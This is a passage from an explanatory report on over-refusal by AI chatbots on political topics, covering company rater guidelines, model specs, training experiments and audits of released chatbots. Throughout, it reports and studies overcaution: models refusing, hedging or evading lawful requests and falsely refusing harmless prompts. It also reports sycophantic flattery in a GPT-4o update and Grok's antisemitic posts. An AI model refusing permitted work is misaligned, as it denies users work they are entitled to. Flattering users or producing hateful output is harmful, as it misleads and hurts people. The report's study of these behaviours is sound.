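The fossil-fuel case supports that defence because the written rule calls for the opposite of what users got, but the timing weakens that support. Kopytoff notes that the guidelines were dated July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December, after ChatGPT's launch. The fossil-fuel rule begins with "a user asked for", which suggests that the company added it in response to a real complaint. If so, the rule shows that OpenAI wanted to correct the refusal, but it doesn't show what the company had told raters before the launch.

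The defence also addresses only part of the charge. A rule against favouritism concerns balance between groups. A chatbot that refused to write admiring poems about any politician would follow the rule, yet it would refuse more requests than one that wrote them about only some politicians.

### The Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the company intended it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. The draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), states that OpenAI had not yet used the rules in that form, though parts came from documentation it had already used for RLHF. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an article in a newsletter on AI training, interprets most of the draft as rules for formatting and filtering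 RLHF data. The draft is probably the closest public document to the instructions OpenAI's raters used.

OpenAI made its guidance on controversial topics a default that users and developers can override, rather than a fixed rule. By default, the chatbot should have no personal opinions or agenda. It should give the strongest reasoning for each significant view and more space to views with more support. If it refuses a request, it should do so in one sentence, without preaching. It breaks a rule if it refuses to translate, summarise or analyse text that the user has supplied, such as border statistics pasted into the conversation.

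Another provision could reward declining to answer. OpenAI ranked possible answers by how well they handle uncertainty, and Interconnects quotes the order from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for a question like the date of a battle. But if the question is whether immigration lowers wages, a rater who believes an answer is wrong should, under this order, prefer no answer to even a hedged version of it. The raters' own politics could then decide which answers rank below a refusal.

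The other provision is "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the chatbot has mentioned the scientific consensus. Ideally, the chatbot replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and OpenAI marks restating the science as worse. The chatbot gave the facts once, so it hasn't hidden anything, but raters who applied the example widely would reward it for backing away from facts whenever a user objected. OpenAI seems to have had doubts, because it asked for feedback on this principle in particular.

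Critics could also point to "Reflect well on OpenAI", one of the draft's three general objectives. OpenAI explains it as respecting social norms and the law, which is milder than the phrase suggests. Still, a rater asked to protect a company's reputation would have some reason to be wary of an essay that people are likely to screenshot and share.

In February 2025 OpenAI adopted its critics' language. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a commitment to "intellectual freedom", under which users can discuss any idea with the model unless its answers would do serious harm. The new text, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*, told the model not to "avoid or censor topics" in ways that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". Kowatek adds that political pressure may have prompted the change. OpenAI also expected objections from the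 other side, acknowledging in a passage quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* that the chatbot may stay neutral on subjects some people consider morally wrong or offensive.

OpenAI wrote the 2025 version to cover every reason it wants its models to refuse. This change got less notice but is more useful for testing the charge of censorship, because a refusal for any reason the document doesn't cover is an error by the company's own standard. Outsiders can therefore identify over-refusals without guessing at policy.

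The 2025 rules also distinguish two kinds of default. A hint in the conversation is enough to override the weaker kind, called a guideline. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override the stronger kind, which includes objectivity. So the chatbot should write an essay arguing for immigration cuts if the user asks for one, but it shouldn't start arguing for them just because it guesses that the user is conservative.

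Later revisions kept this structure. In September 2025 OpenAI adopted a refusal style it calls safe completion, which it expected to make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. The same article gives an example of soft moderation that OpenAI treats as a violation, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and the chatbot starts with a list of ethical questions to consider. The compliant reply mentions regulation and provides the plan.

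The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style. The model should still be objective by default. According to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users can still explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses they would like it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with its predecessor line by line and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

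On paper, OpenAI's chatbot should have written the immigration essay for a user who asked under every version since the 2023 excerpt. The one real obstacle was the clause on influencing the political process. OpenAI has consistently told the chatbot to withhold its own opinion. A chatbot that follows that policy still gives the user the arguments, though a critic may dislike the policy.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

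Anthropic once gave its raters far less instruction. When its researchers collected their public dataset of comparisons in 2022, they mostly let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. If a model learned to be cautious from that data, its caution would therefore reflect the raters' judgement more than company policy.

Anthropic now relies on a long constitution, which it published in January 2026 and addresses mainly to the model. It wants Claude to be even-handed, offer balanced information on political questions and, by default, keep its views on issues like abortion to itself, much as professionals do when they deal with the public. It also wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. For the immigration essay, this leads to the same result as OpenAI's rules.

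The two companies differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. It is easier to hold a company to specific rules, because anyone can check whether a chatbot supplied an argument without qualifiers, while readers may disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

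Google's published policy for its Gemini app is to offer a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without saying how to answer. In February 2024, after Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan acknowledged that the model had also become far more cautious than the company intended, refusing some harmless prompts outright because it misclassified them as sensitive. This resembles the over-generalisation that Ouyang and colleagues had predicted, although Raghavan did not attribute it to raters.

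When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated subjects. It also reported that refusals on such subjects had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. Meta was evidently trying to reduce refusals, but the figures don't show what it told its raters.

The most specific evidence of instructions about particular topics concerns Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 Business Insider reported, based on internal documents and interviews with workers who train the chatbot Grok, that the company had told these "tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It had also listed subjects, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, to avoid unless the user raised them. Some of the workers thought the training favoured right-wing views.

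If the report is accurate, a company did tell raters to steer a chatbot away from named subjects, and the direction was the opposite of the one ChatGPT's critics complained about. Because the instructions made an exception for users who raise the subject, a chatbot trained this way should still answer a direct question about antisemitism. But it would be less likely to mention racism in a reply about housing, for example, and a user would find that omission harder to notice than a refusal.

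A company can also change a chatbot's behavior quickly without raters, by editing its system prompt. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X.

### How much of the ranking people still do

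Companies have been shifting the job of judging answers from people to models for years. In its 2023 post, OpenAI was building on Anthropic's Constitutional AI and a related technique that derives rewards from rules. OpenAI later introduced deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the company's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. A second model with access to the rules grades the results.

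Anthropic describes a similar arrangement. When it published the constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Claude now does some of the work that OpenAI's 40 contractors did for InstructGPT. Anthropic still lists human feedback alongside AI feedback when it describes how it trains recent models.

Neither company gives the proportions. In its March 2026 article, OpenAI says only that different aspects of behaviour often require different techniques. After the October revision, it was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Interconnects observed in 2024 that complex contracts with outside suppliers often restricted the comparison data, and that the biggest providers disclosed hardly anything about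 how they did RLHF. Their level of disclosure seems to have changed little since.

If a chatbot released in 2026 avoids a subject, the cause is more likely than it was in 2022 to be the written rules and how a grading model interprets them, and less likely to be the personal tastes of a few dozen contractors. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and people from the company's legal, policy and communications teams also give input. Critics now have more to examine if they suspect deliberate policy, and probably less if they blame biased raters.

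The clearest documented case of human feedback changing a released chatbot involves users, who are also raters in a sense. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. People soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed account of the failure at the start of May.

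The update added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI believed that the combination of this signal and several other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. The ordinary tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

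The episode confirms the mechanism from the previous section in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Rewarding a mild preference produced a conspicuous habit that nobody at the company had wanted. That habit was agreement, so the episode counts against the charge of censorship. A chatbot trained this way would write the immigration essay and praise the user for the idea. It might evade facts that the user would rather not hear, but that is different from the refusals critics complain about.

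User feedback can also reduce avoidance. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, and credited user feedback for the change.

### The executive order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has used its position as a customer to put pressure on how companies train models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle says developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma that models should not favour.

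In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance giving agencies until March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. After that, the requirement was to reach companies through the terms of federal contracts. The order lets vendors show they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing such things as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, so it rewards companies for publishing documents like the Model Spec. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of July 2026 could affect companies that sell nothing to the government. Chinese rules already apply to developers regardless of who their customers are.

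Neither the order nor the guidance specifies what raters should do with a question about abortion. A company could try to meet the neutrality principle by having raters reward even-handed answers or even-handed refusals, which take less work and are less likely to include a partisan sentence. The truth-seeking principle calls for truthful answers to factual questions, so it should discourage refusals of them. It does less to discourage refusals of requests for one-sided essays.

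OpenAI committed to intellectual freedom five months before the order, so the order can't explain that commitment. But it does give companies a financial reason to keep such commitments, and perhaps to watch for one kind of political bias more closely than the other.

### Between the instruction and the finished model

The day after OpenAI released its rater guidelines, the blogger Boucher (2023) found that ChatGPT was still adding qualifiers to the argument for fossil fuels, contrary to the guidelines (*Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave Who Gets to Decide*). Boucher's broader complaint was that OpenAI had described its intentions and progress when readers needed to know its methods.

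An instruction like "without qualifiers" could have failed to affect the model's answers for several reasons. The raters may have worked before OpenAI wrote it. They may have read it and still preferred the more careful essay, or followed it on too few prompts about energy to outweigh a general preference for hedging. The reward model could have learned the rule for fossil fuels but not for immigration. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the comparison data, the guidelines in force on the day of each judgement, and preferably a record of what staff told raters at the weekly meetings.

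OpenAI gives similar reasons for its models falling short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The company also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

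OpenAI has started to test how well its models follow its written rules, using a set of scenarios presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The company reports that newer models comply better, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules it wrote later. The tests score only the finished chatbot, so they can't show whether a failure came from the raters.

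## Experiments that change the training data and measure what the model avoids

Since 2022, several teams have changed one part of a model's training and measured the effect on its refusals. Their experiments show that human rankings can teach a model to avoid controversial questions, and that a few hundred example answers can teach it much the same habit without any rankings.

### Anthropic's raters and the reward for evasion

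The best-documented case of rankings causing avoidance comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected two sets of comparisons. Raters chatted with a model of 52 billion weights that gave two replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice, edits or answers and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic then trained the reward model to favour the less harmful one.

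Anthropic ended up with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Early in the project, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to raters rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests.

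Suppose a rater asks a question meant to draw out a racist answer, and the model offers two replies, "I can't answer that" and a thoughtful paragraph on why the premise is false. The canned reply can't hurt anyone, but the paragraph might contain a clumsy phrase. A rater who is asked only which reply is more harmful, and not which is more useful, picks the paragraph, so the reward model learns that the canned reply was better.

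Anthropic also trained a model on the helpfulness comparisons alone. This is fairly close to the ideal experiment, because the two models differ mainly in their comparison data. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was often evasive in sensitive discussions, and the researchers suspect it became more so during training. The helpfulness-only model seems to have become more willing to help, even with dangerous requests. The harmlessness rankings are therefore the most likely cause of the evasion. However, most of the test prompts were deliberate provocations, so the results don't show how often the assistant would have refused a civil request for an essay on immigration.

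A footnote in the *Constitutional AI* paper suggests that telling raters to pick the more harmful reply could have contributed to the problem. Each conversation continued from the reply the rater picked, so the harmlessness conversations became steadily more harmful and probably contained few good ways of handling a hostile question. Bai, Jones and colleagues had already advised other developers not to copy this design. If the footnote is right, much of the problem came from the task Anthropic set, and the raters' own preference for caution may not have been the main cause.

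The reward models give some further evidence, because those trained mainly on harmlessness or mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A model trained mostly on harmlessness therefore tended to score the reply that raters had found less helpful higher than the more helpful one. This is a stronger effect than the coin-toss accuracy that Siththaranjan and colleagues later measured on Anthropic's public data, because a model that does worse than chance penalises useful answers. The researchers largely solved the problem by training on a mixture of both sets.

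The mixed reward model did not favour non-answers in general. On a test question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent reply containing subtle errors far above one that admitted ignorance and suggested Google. It may have favoured evasive replies only when the request was provocative.

### Replacing the rankings with written principles

Constitutional AI was Anthropic's attempt to get rid of the evasion. The company kept people's rankings for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness, guided by 16 short written principles. The aim was an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but would always explain its objections. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like this:

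1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It typically complies.
2. They ask the same model to criticise its answer in light of one principle, chosen at random, and then to rewrite it. They repeat this until they have four rewrites for each prompt.
3. They fine-tune a base model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
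4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model reads the conversation, a principle and both answers, and judges which is better. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the judge assigns to the two options become a comparison.
5. The researchers train a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then run reinforcement learning as before.

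To measure the result, Anthropic had raters chat with pairs of models and choose between their replies over 18,000 times, then turned the choices into Elo scores. This time it told the raters that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that was less evasive and explained its objections.

The models trained on AI judgements scored much higher for harmlessness than those trained on human rankings, with little loss of helpfulness. They were "virtually never evasive". When the judging model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

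Raters received the new instruction only in these tests. The human-ranked model had still learned from the old comparisons, so the experiment did not try the simplest remedy of asking raters a better question and retraining the model on their answers. The human-ranked model was also at a disadvantage, because raters judged it by a different standard from the one used for its training data.

In the later stages of training, the human-ranked model's harmlessness score fell, but the model kept improving on a separate scale that estimated the absolute harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that raters were now marking it down for this. If so, whether raters reward evasion depends a great deal on the question they are asked. However, the new raters came from a different supplier, which may account for part of the change.

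The improvement can't all be attributed to the AI judgements. Reinforcement learning for the new models started from a model that had already learned to imitate the rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive, while the human-ranked models started from a base model. Imitating those answers may have removed much of the evasion by itself.

Assistants trained too much on AI judges' verdicts became harsh or added stock reassurances, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those probabilities gave more extreme responses. Anthropic got better behaviour by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the reward formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' rewards, compared with about 4.6 for a 99% preference.

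A non-evasive assistant may still refuse. In the wifi example, the final answer calls hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. A user who asked for a lawful but offensive essay could still be refused, but would at least know why. Constitutional AI therefore does more to address the complaint that chatbots dodge questions without saying so than the complaint that they refuse too often.

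### Avoidance learned from example answers

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested how the amount of safety training affects refusals. They trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They describe this as part of RLHF, but the procedure they cite is for supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment most likely shows the effect of example answers rather than rankings.

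More safety data led to more false refusals. On ordinary prompts, the rate stayed at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the researchers chose because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a Christmas Crack recipe. The average helpfulness score hardly changed, so a company that tracked only that score could easily miss that its model avoided a few subjects.

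In one of Meta's examples, a user taking part in a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes. Versions of the model trained on up to 10% of the safety data supply them, and those trained on 1% to 10% add a reminder not to hurt anyone. At 25%, the model refuses the request but still offers a few mild jokes. At 50% and 100%, it offers none and recommends inoffensive wit instead.

The training examples that Meta published include a similar refusal, in which a user asks for a brutal, sweary roast and the answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead. Meta's reward model for safety scored the jokes from the 1% version at 0.05 and the refusal from the 50% version at 0.94. Its reward model for helpfulness gave the jokes the higher score, 0.65 against 0.41.

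Meta used another technique that can produce refusals without rankings. It put a hidden instruction to be safe and responsible before a prompt, collected the model's answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. In one published example, a user asks for a "silly guide" to convince someone that the moon landing was faked, and the model refuses to promote misinformation. Touvron and colleagues found that using the technique on ordinary prompts led to more false refusals, so they used it only on hostile prompts and kept only the answers that their safety reward model scored higher than the originals.

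The wording of example refusals also makes a difference. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on 1,024 general examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. They used no rankings and varied only the form of the 256 answers. Some began with a stock apology such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason. Others gave only the apology or only the reason.

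The researchers then tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including those in XSTest, a widely used set. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of the models, trained on both the apology and the reason, apologised, said it couldn't provide information that might cause harm, and advised caution when handling balloons. The same model trained only on reasons gave instructions.

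| Form of the 256 example answers | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless XSTest prompts answered | Mistral-7B: harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Apology only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 83% |

Removing the apology made the model only slightly less safe. When Llama had learned both the apology and the reasons, it complied with 2% of the requests in each of two harmful sets. When it had learned only the reasons, it complied with 2% of one set and 6% of the other. The researchers think that a fixed opening phrase encourages a model to react to surface features, such as the words "blow up", instead of to what the user wants. This would also help explain why such small changes to the examples matter so much. If the same holds for politics, a model could learn to give a stock line about not taking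 sides in response to words like "abortion" or "border", but the experiment didn't test political prompts.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a model to refuse political requests. They reasoned that a civics tutor might need to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They used hidden instructions to make Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write refusals to about 40,000 requests for propaganda, manipulation or targeted persuasion. Another model checked that each answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained Qwen on these answers so that it would refuse without the instructions. As in the previous experiment, they used example answers and no rankings.

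Refusals of the targeted political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but refusals of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% (5 prompts) to 74% (185 prompts). The training covered only politics, while XSTest consists of safe questions whose wording suggests many kinds of harm, so the model had learned a general habit of refusing. On three broader tests of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, which would look like a success to a company that didn't also measure refusals of harmless prompts.

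Changes to the training data limited the spread. In a separate comparison, the researchers included harmless questions with proper answers in the training data. The model refused 15.2% of the XSTest prompts when those answers came from an outside source and 5.2% when Qwen had written them itself. The researchers also wrote matched pairs of prompts on the same political subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something acceptable. Training on such pairs cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. Out of 1,539 pairs, the model wrongly refused about 443 fewer acceptable requests and let through about 64 more that it should have refused.

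The immigration essay would be hard to classify under this policy because it is persuasive but need not manipulate anyone. If a company counted it as targeted persuasion, refusing to write it would not be an over-refusal.

All these experiments trained models on example answers, so they don't show whether training on comparisons between answers pushes a model towards refusal more or less strongly. An experiment on a different kind of refusal suggests that there is no general rule. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image, so declining was the right response. It compared supervised fine-tuning with methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers.

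Supervised fine-tuning raised refusal rates from between 14% and 35% to between 88% and 95% across all three models. Direct preference optimisation raised them to 89% in one model but only to 31% and 40% in the other two. A related method, SimPO, barely changed them. Many of the new refusals were muddled. After supervised fine-tuning, up to 31% of one model's responses both refused and attempted an answer. None of the trained models refused a simple request to describe an image, so in this case the refusals did not spread to an obviously answerable task.

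### Rewarding answers to both sides

Phan and colleagues, whose questions about Christianity and Islam drew such different replies from GPT-5.5, also tried to train that sort of inconsistency out of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of human rankings. They trained it on about 1,000 prompts derived from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

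Half the prompts asked how good or bad something was, such as a party's policy or a public figure. Gemini scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores into rewards that ran from −4 for a refusal or extreme hedging to +2 for a direct, thoughtful answer. The other half asked neutrally for information about a subject. Gemini compared each of these answers with two prepared texts, one subtly left-wing and one subtly right-wing, and gave the best score to an answer midway between them. The researchers multiplied that score by another for helpfulness. A balanced and useful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but noncommittal one 4, and a useful but strongly slanted one 3.

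The researchers rewarded both balance and helpfulness because a model rewarded only for balance can hedge or refuse on every subject, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant the prompt suggests. The neutrality principle in the US executive order also does not prevent a model from hedging or refusing on every subject.

In the main test, the researchers asked models for positive and negative accounts of each subject in 50 pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 judged how similarly a model framed the two sides (sentiment consistency) and how helpful each answer was (helpfulness consistency). The researchers also ran Anthropic's published test of even-handedness, which checks whether a model treats matching requests from opposing sides alike. On that test, the training raised Qwen's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and cut its refusals from 4%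 to 0%.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | 8% |
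| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | 10% |

The first two columns make the trained model look better than it is, because some of the test prompts follow the same pattern as its training prompts and the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. Anthropic's test is fairer because its prompts are quite different from the training prompts. On that test, refusals fell only slightly. Even if each refusal had caused a different pair of requests to fail the test, the drop in refusals would account for only about half of the gain in even-handedness. The rest must have come from changes in how the model answered.

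Among the released models, refusals were also rarer than half-hearted answers. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of Anthropic's requests but scored only 76.3% for helpfulness on the paired subjects. Scores also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% when asked to argue that something was good or bad, but only 38.9% when the request was worded as "tell me how" good or bad it was. A user who wanted the immigration essay would do better to ask for an argument than for an opinion, which fits the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

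Anthropic places an instruction to be even-handed before conversations on Claude's website, and Phan and colleagues tested its effect separately. Adding it to Claude Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful.

These scores depend on what the judges count as balanced and helpful. When the researchers repeated the main test with three other judging models, the scores shifted, but the trained Qwen kept the highest average. But all the judges were language models and may overlook the same problems. The topics come from American and Western politics. The midpoint between two slanted texts also isn't necessarily the truth, and a user might reasonably want a chatbot to treat well-supported claims differently from poorly supported ones.

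### How much applies to large commercial chatbots

Anthropic's experience in 2022 generalizes best as evidence that human rankings can cause avoidance. The model was large for its time, the raters were the kind that companies hire, and Anthropic had good reason to look for a less embarrassing explanation. But the result depended on a particular task, and InstructGPT's raters, who put helpfulness first, would have pushed their model away from avoidance.

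The largest numbers in the later experiments probably don't carry over to commercial chatbots. The model that refused 74% of harmless prompts was trained only on refusals, which no company would do with a product. In Llama 2's training mix, safety examples made up at most a tenth of the data, and false refusals of ordinary prompts were very rare. Model size may also help, since Bai, Jones and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less affected by the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Over-refusal in a commercial chatbot is therefore likely to be concentrated in requests that resemble forbidden ones, and these include much of political argument.

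The remedies seem more likely to carry over to larger models, because they don't rely on the model being small. Companies can show a model acceptable and unacceptable requests on the same subject, remove stock apologies from example answers, or reward direct answers to both sides. These changes took between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of examples, which is a small number for a large developer. A company that knows its chatbot avoids a lawful subject can probably reduce the avoidance, so avoidance that lasts for years is harder to excuse as an accident of training.

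In Phan and colleagues' tests of older releases, OpenAI's helpfulness score on political subjects rose from 53.5% for GPT-4 to 86.8% for GPT-5, fell to 50.8% for GPT-5.2, then recovered to 76.3% for GPT-5.5. The scores don't show whether raters contributed to these changes. None of these experiments included the test needed to find out, in which a company would retrain one of its own models with new rankings of lawful political answers, change only the raters' instructions, and publish the results.

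## Tests of released chatbots on controversial questions

By late 2025, most leading chatbots would set out the arguments for almost any lawful political position. Most of the requests they refused were for social media posts taking one side. Auditors broadly agree on that trend, but their scores differ widely. One study recorded no refusals, while in another a recent model completed fewer than a third of the requests. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the auditors asked for and how they counted the answers.

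Auditors send a fixed list of prompts to a model, through either the public app or the API that software developers use. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so careful auditors repeat every prompt, though The Future of Free Speech sent each one only once. Auditors then sort the answers into categories such as complied, evaded and refused. People can sort a few hundred answers, but for thousands, auditors usually have another language model do it.

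A chatbot's measured refusal rate can depend on what counts as a refusal and how the request is worded. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot five times for a Facebook post in favour of cutting legal immigration by half. The five answers are the post, the post with a longer rebuttal, an overview of both sides, a post against the cut, and a one-line apology. The refusal rate is 20% if only the apology counts, 40% if the post against the cut counts too, and 60% if every answer without the requested post counts. If the auditor instead asks, "Some people want to cut legal immigration by half. What are their arguments?", the chatbot may well answer all five times, for a refusal rate of zero.

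Smaller changes in wording also affect how often chatbots comply. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that on SpeechMap, a public database of such tests, models complied with 61% of requests to argue for traditional gender roles and 92.6% of requests with the genders reversed. They complied with 92.7% of requests to argue for banning AI because of the risk of weapons of mass destruction, but with 75% when the prompt also called for destroying all existing models.

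### Two tests from early 2024

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, carried out an early audit for The Future of Free Speech. They wrote 28 lawful prompts that were likely to offend somebody, on subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. Ten asked what arguments people give for a view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one.

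The five chatbots in the final scores complied with 59% of the prompts, hence the widely repeated figure that chatbots refused more than 40%. They answered 94% of the questions about arguments but wrote only 39% of the requested posts, so the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts. If the audit had contained 18 questions about arguments and ten requests for posts, the same chatbots would have refused about 26%.

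Some of the refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots wrote a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, and none wrote the opposite post. The results for banning abortion were the same. The fifth chatbot, Anthropic's Claude 2, was the most restrictive in the audit but the most even-handed on these requests, because it refused to write any of the 18 posts.

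The auditors were lenient about what counted as an answer. When they asked for the arguments against transgender women competing, a chatbot called Pi wrote 55 words on the arguments and 92 on why they were wrong, and the auditors counted this as an answer. They also ran their 28 prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged one, although ChatGPT had refused eight. The filter can't explain most of these refusals, so the model's training or a hidden instruction is a more likely cause.

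In March 2024 the technology site Gizmodo published a smaller test, *We Tested AI Censorship*, in which Zeff and Germain put 20 prompts to the consumer versions of five chatbots. Google's Gemini refused ten and xAI's Grok refused none. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each refused the same three, which concerned popular pornography sites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. So Gemini was the only chatbot that refused a political question, but the others equivocated on many subjects, including racism in American police forces.

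Zeff and Germain asked Micah Hill-Smith, the founder of the AI research firm Artificial Analysis, where the refusals came from. Hill-Smith attributed them to RLHF, but also said it was "very difficult to pinpoint reinforcement learning". This was an expert's opinion about how the industry works, and neither Hill-Smith nor the reporters had examined any company's comparison data.

The attribution to human ranking fits Gemini worst, and Gemini accounted for ten of the 19 refusals. When asked where Gaza is, it suggested trying Google Search, while every other chatbot gave the location. Raters who prefer cautious answers would have little reason to mark down an answer that gave Gaza's location. Zeff and Germain themselves suggest that a filter may have stopped such prompts before they reached the model. Google had also announced in December 2023 that it would restrict its chatbot's answers to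 election questions, so it was already limiting subjects by policy.

### SpeechMap and the problem of the judge

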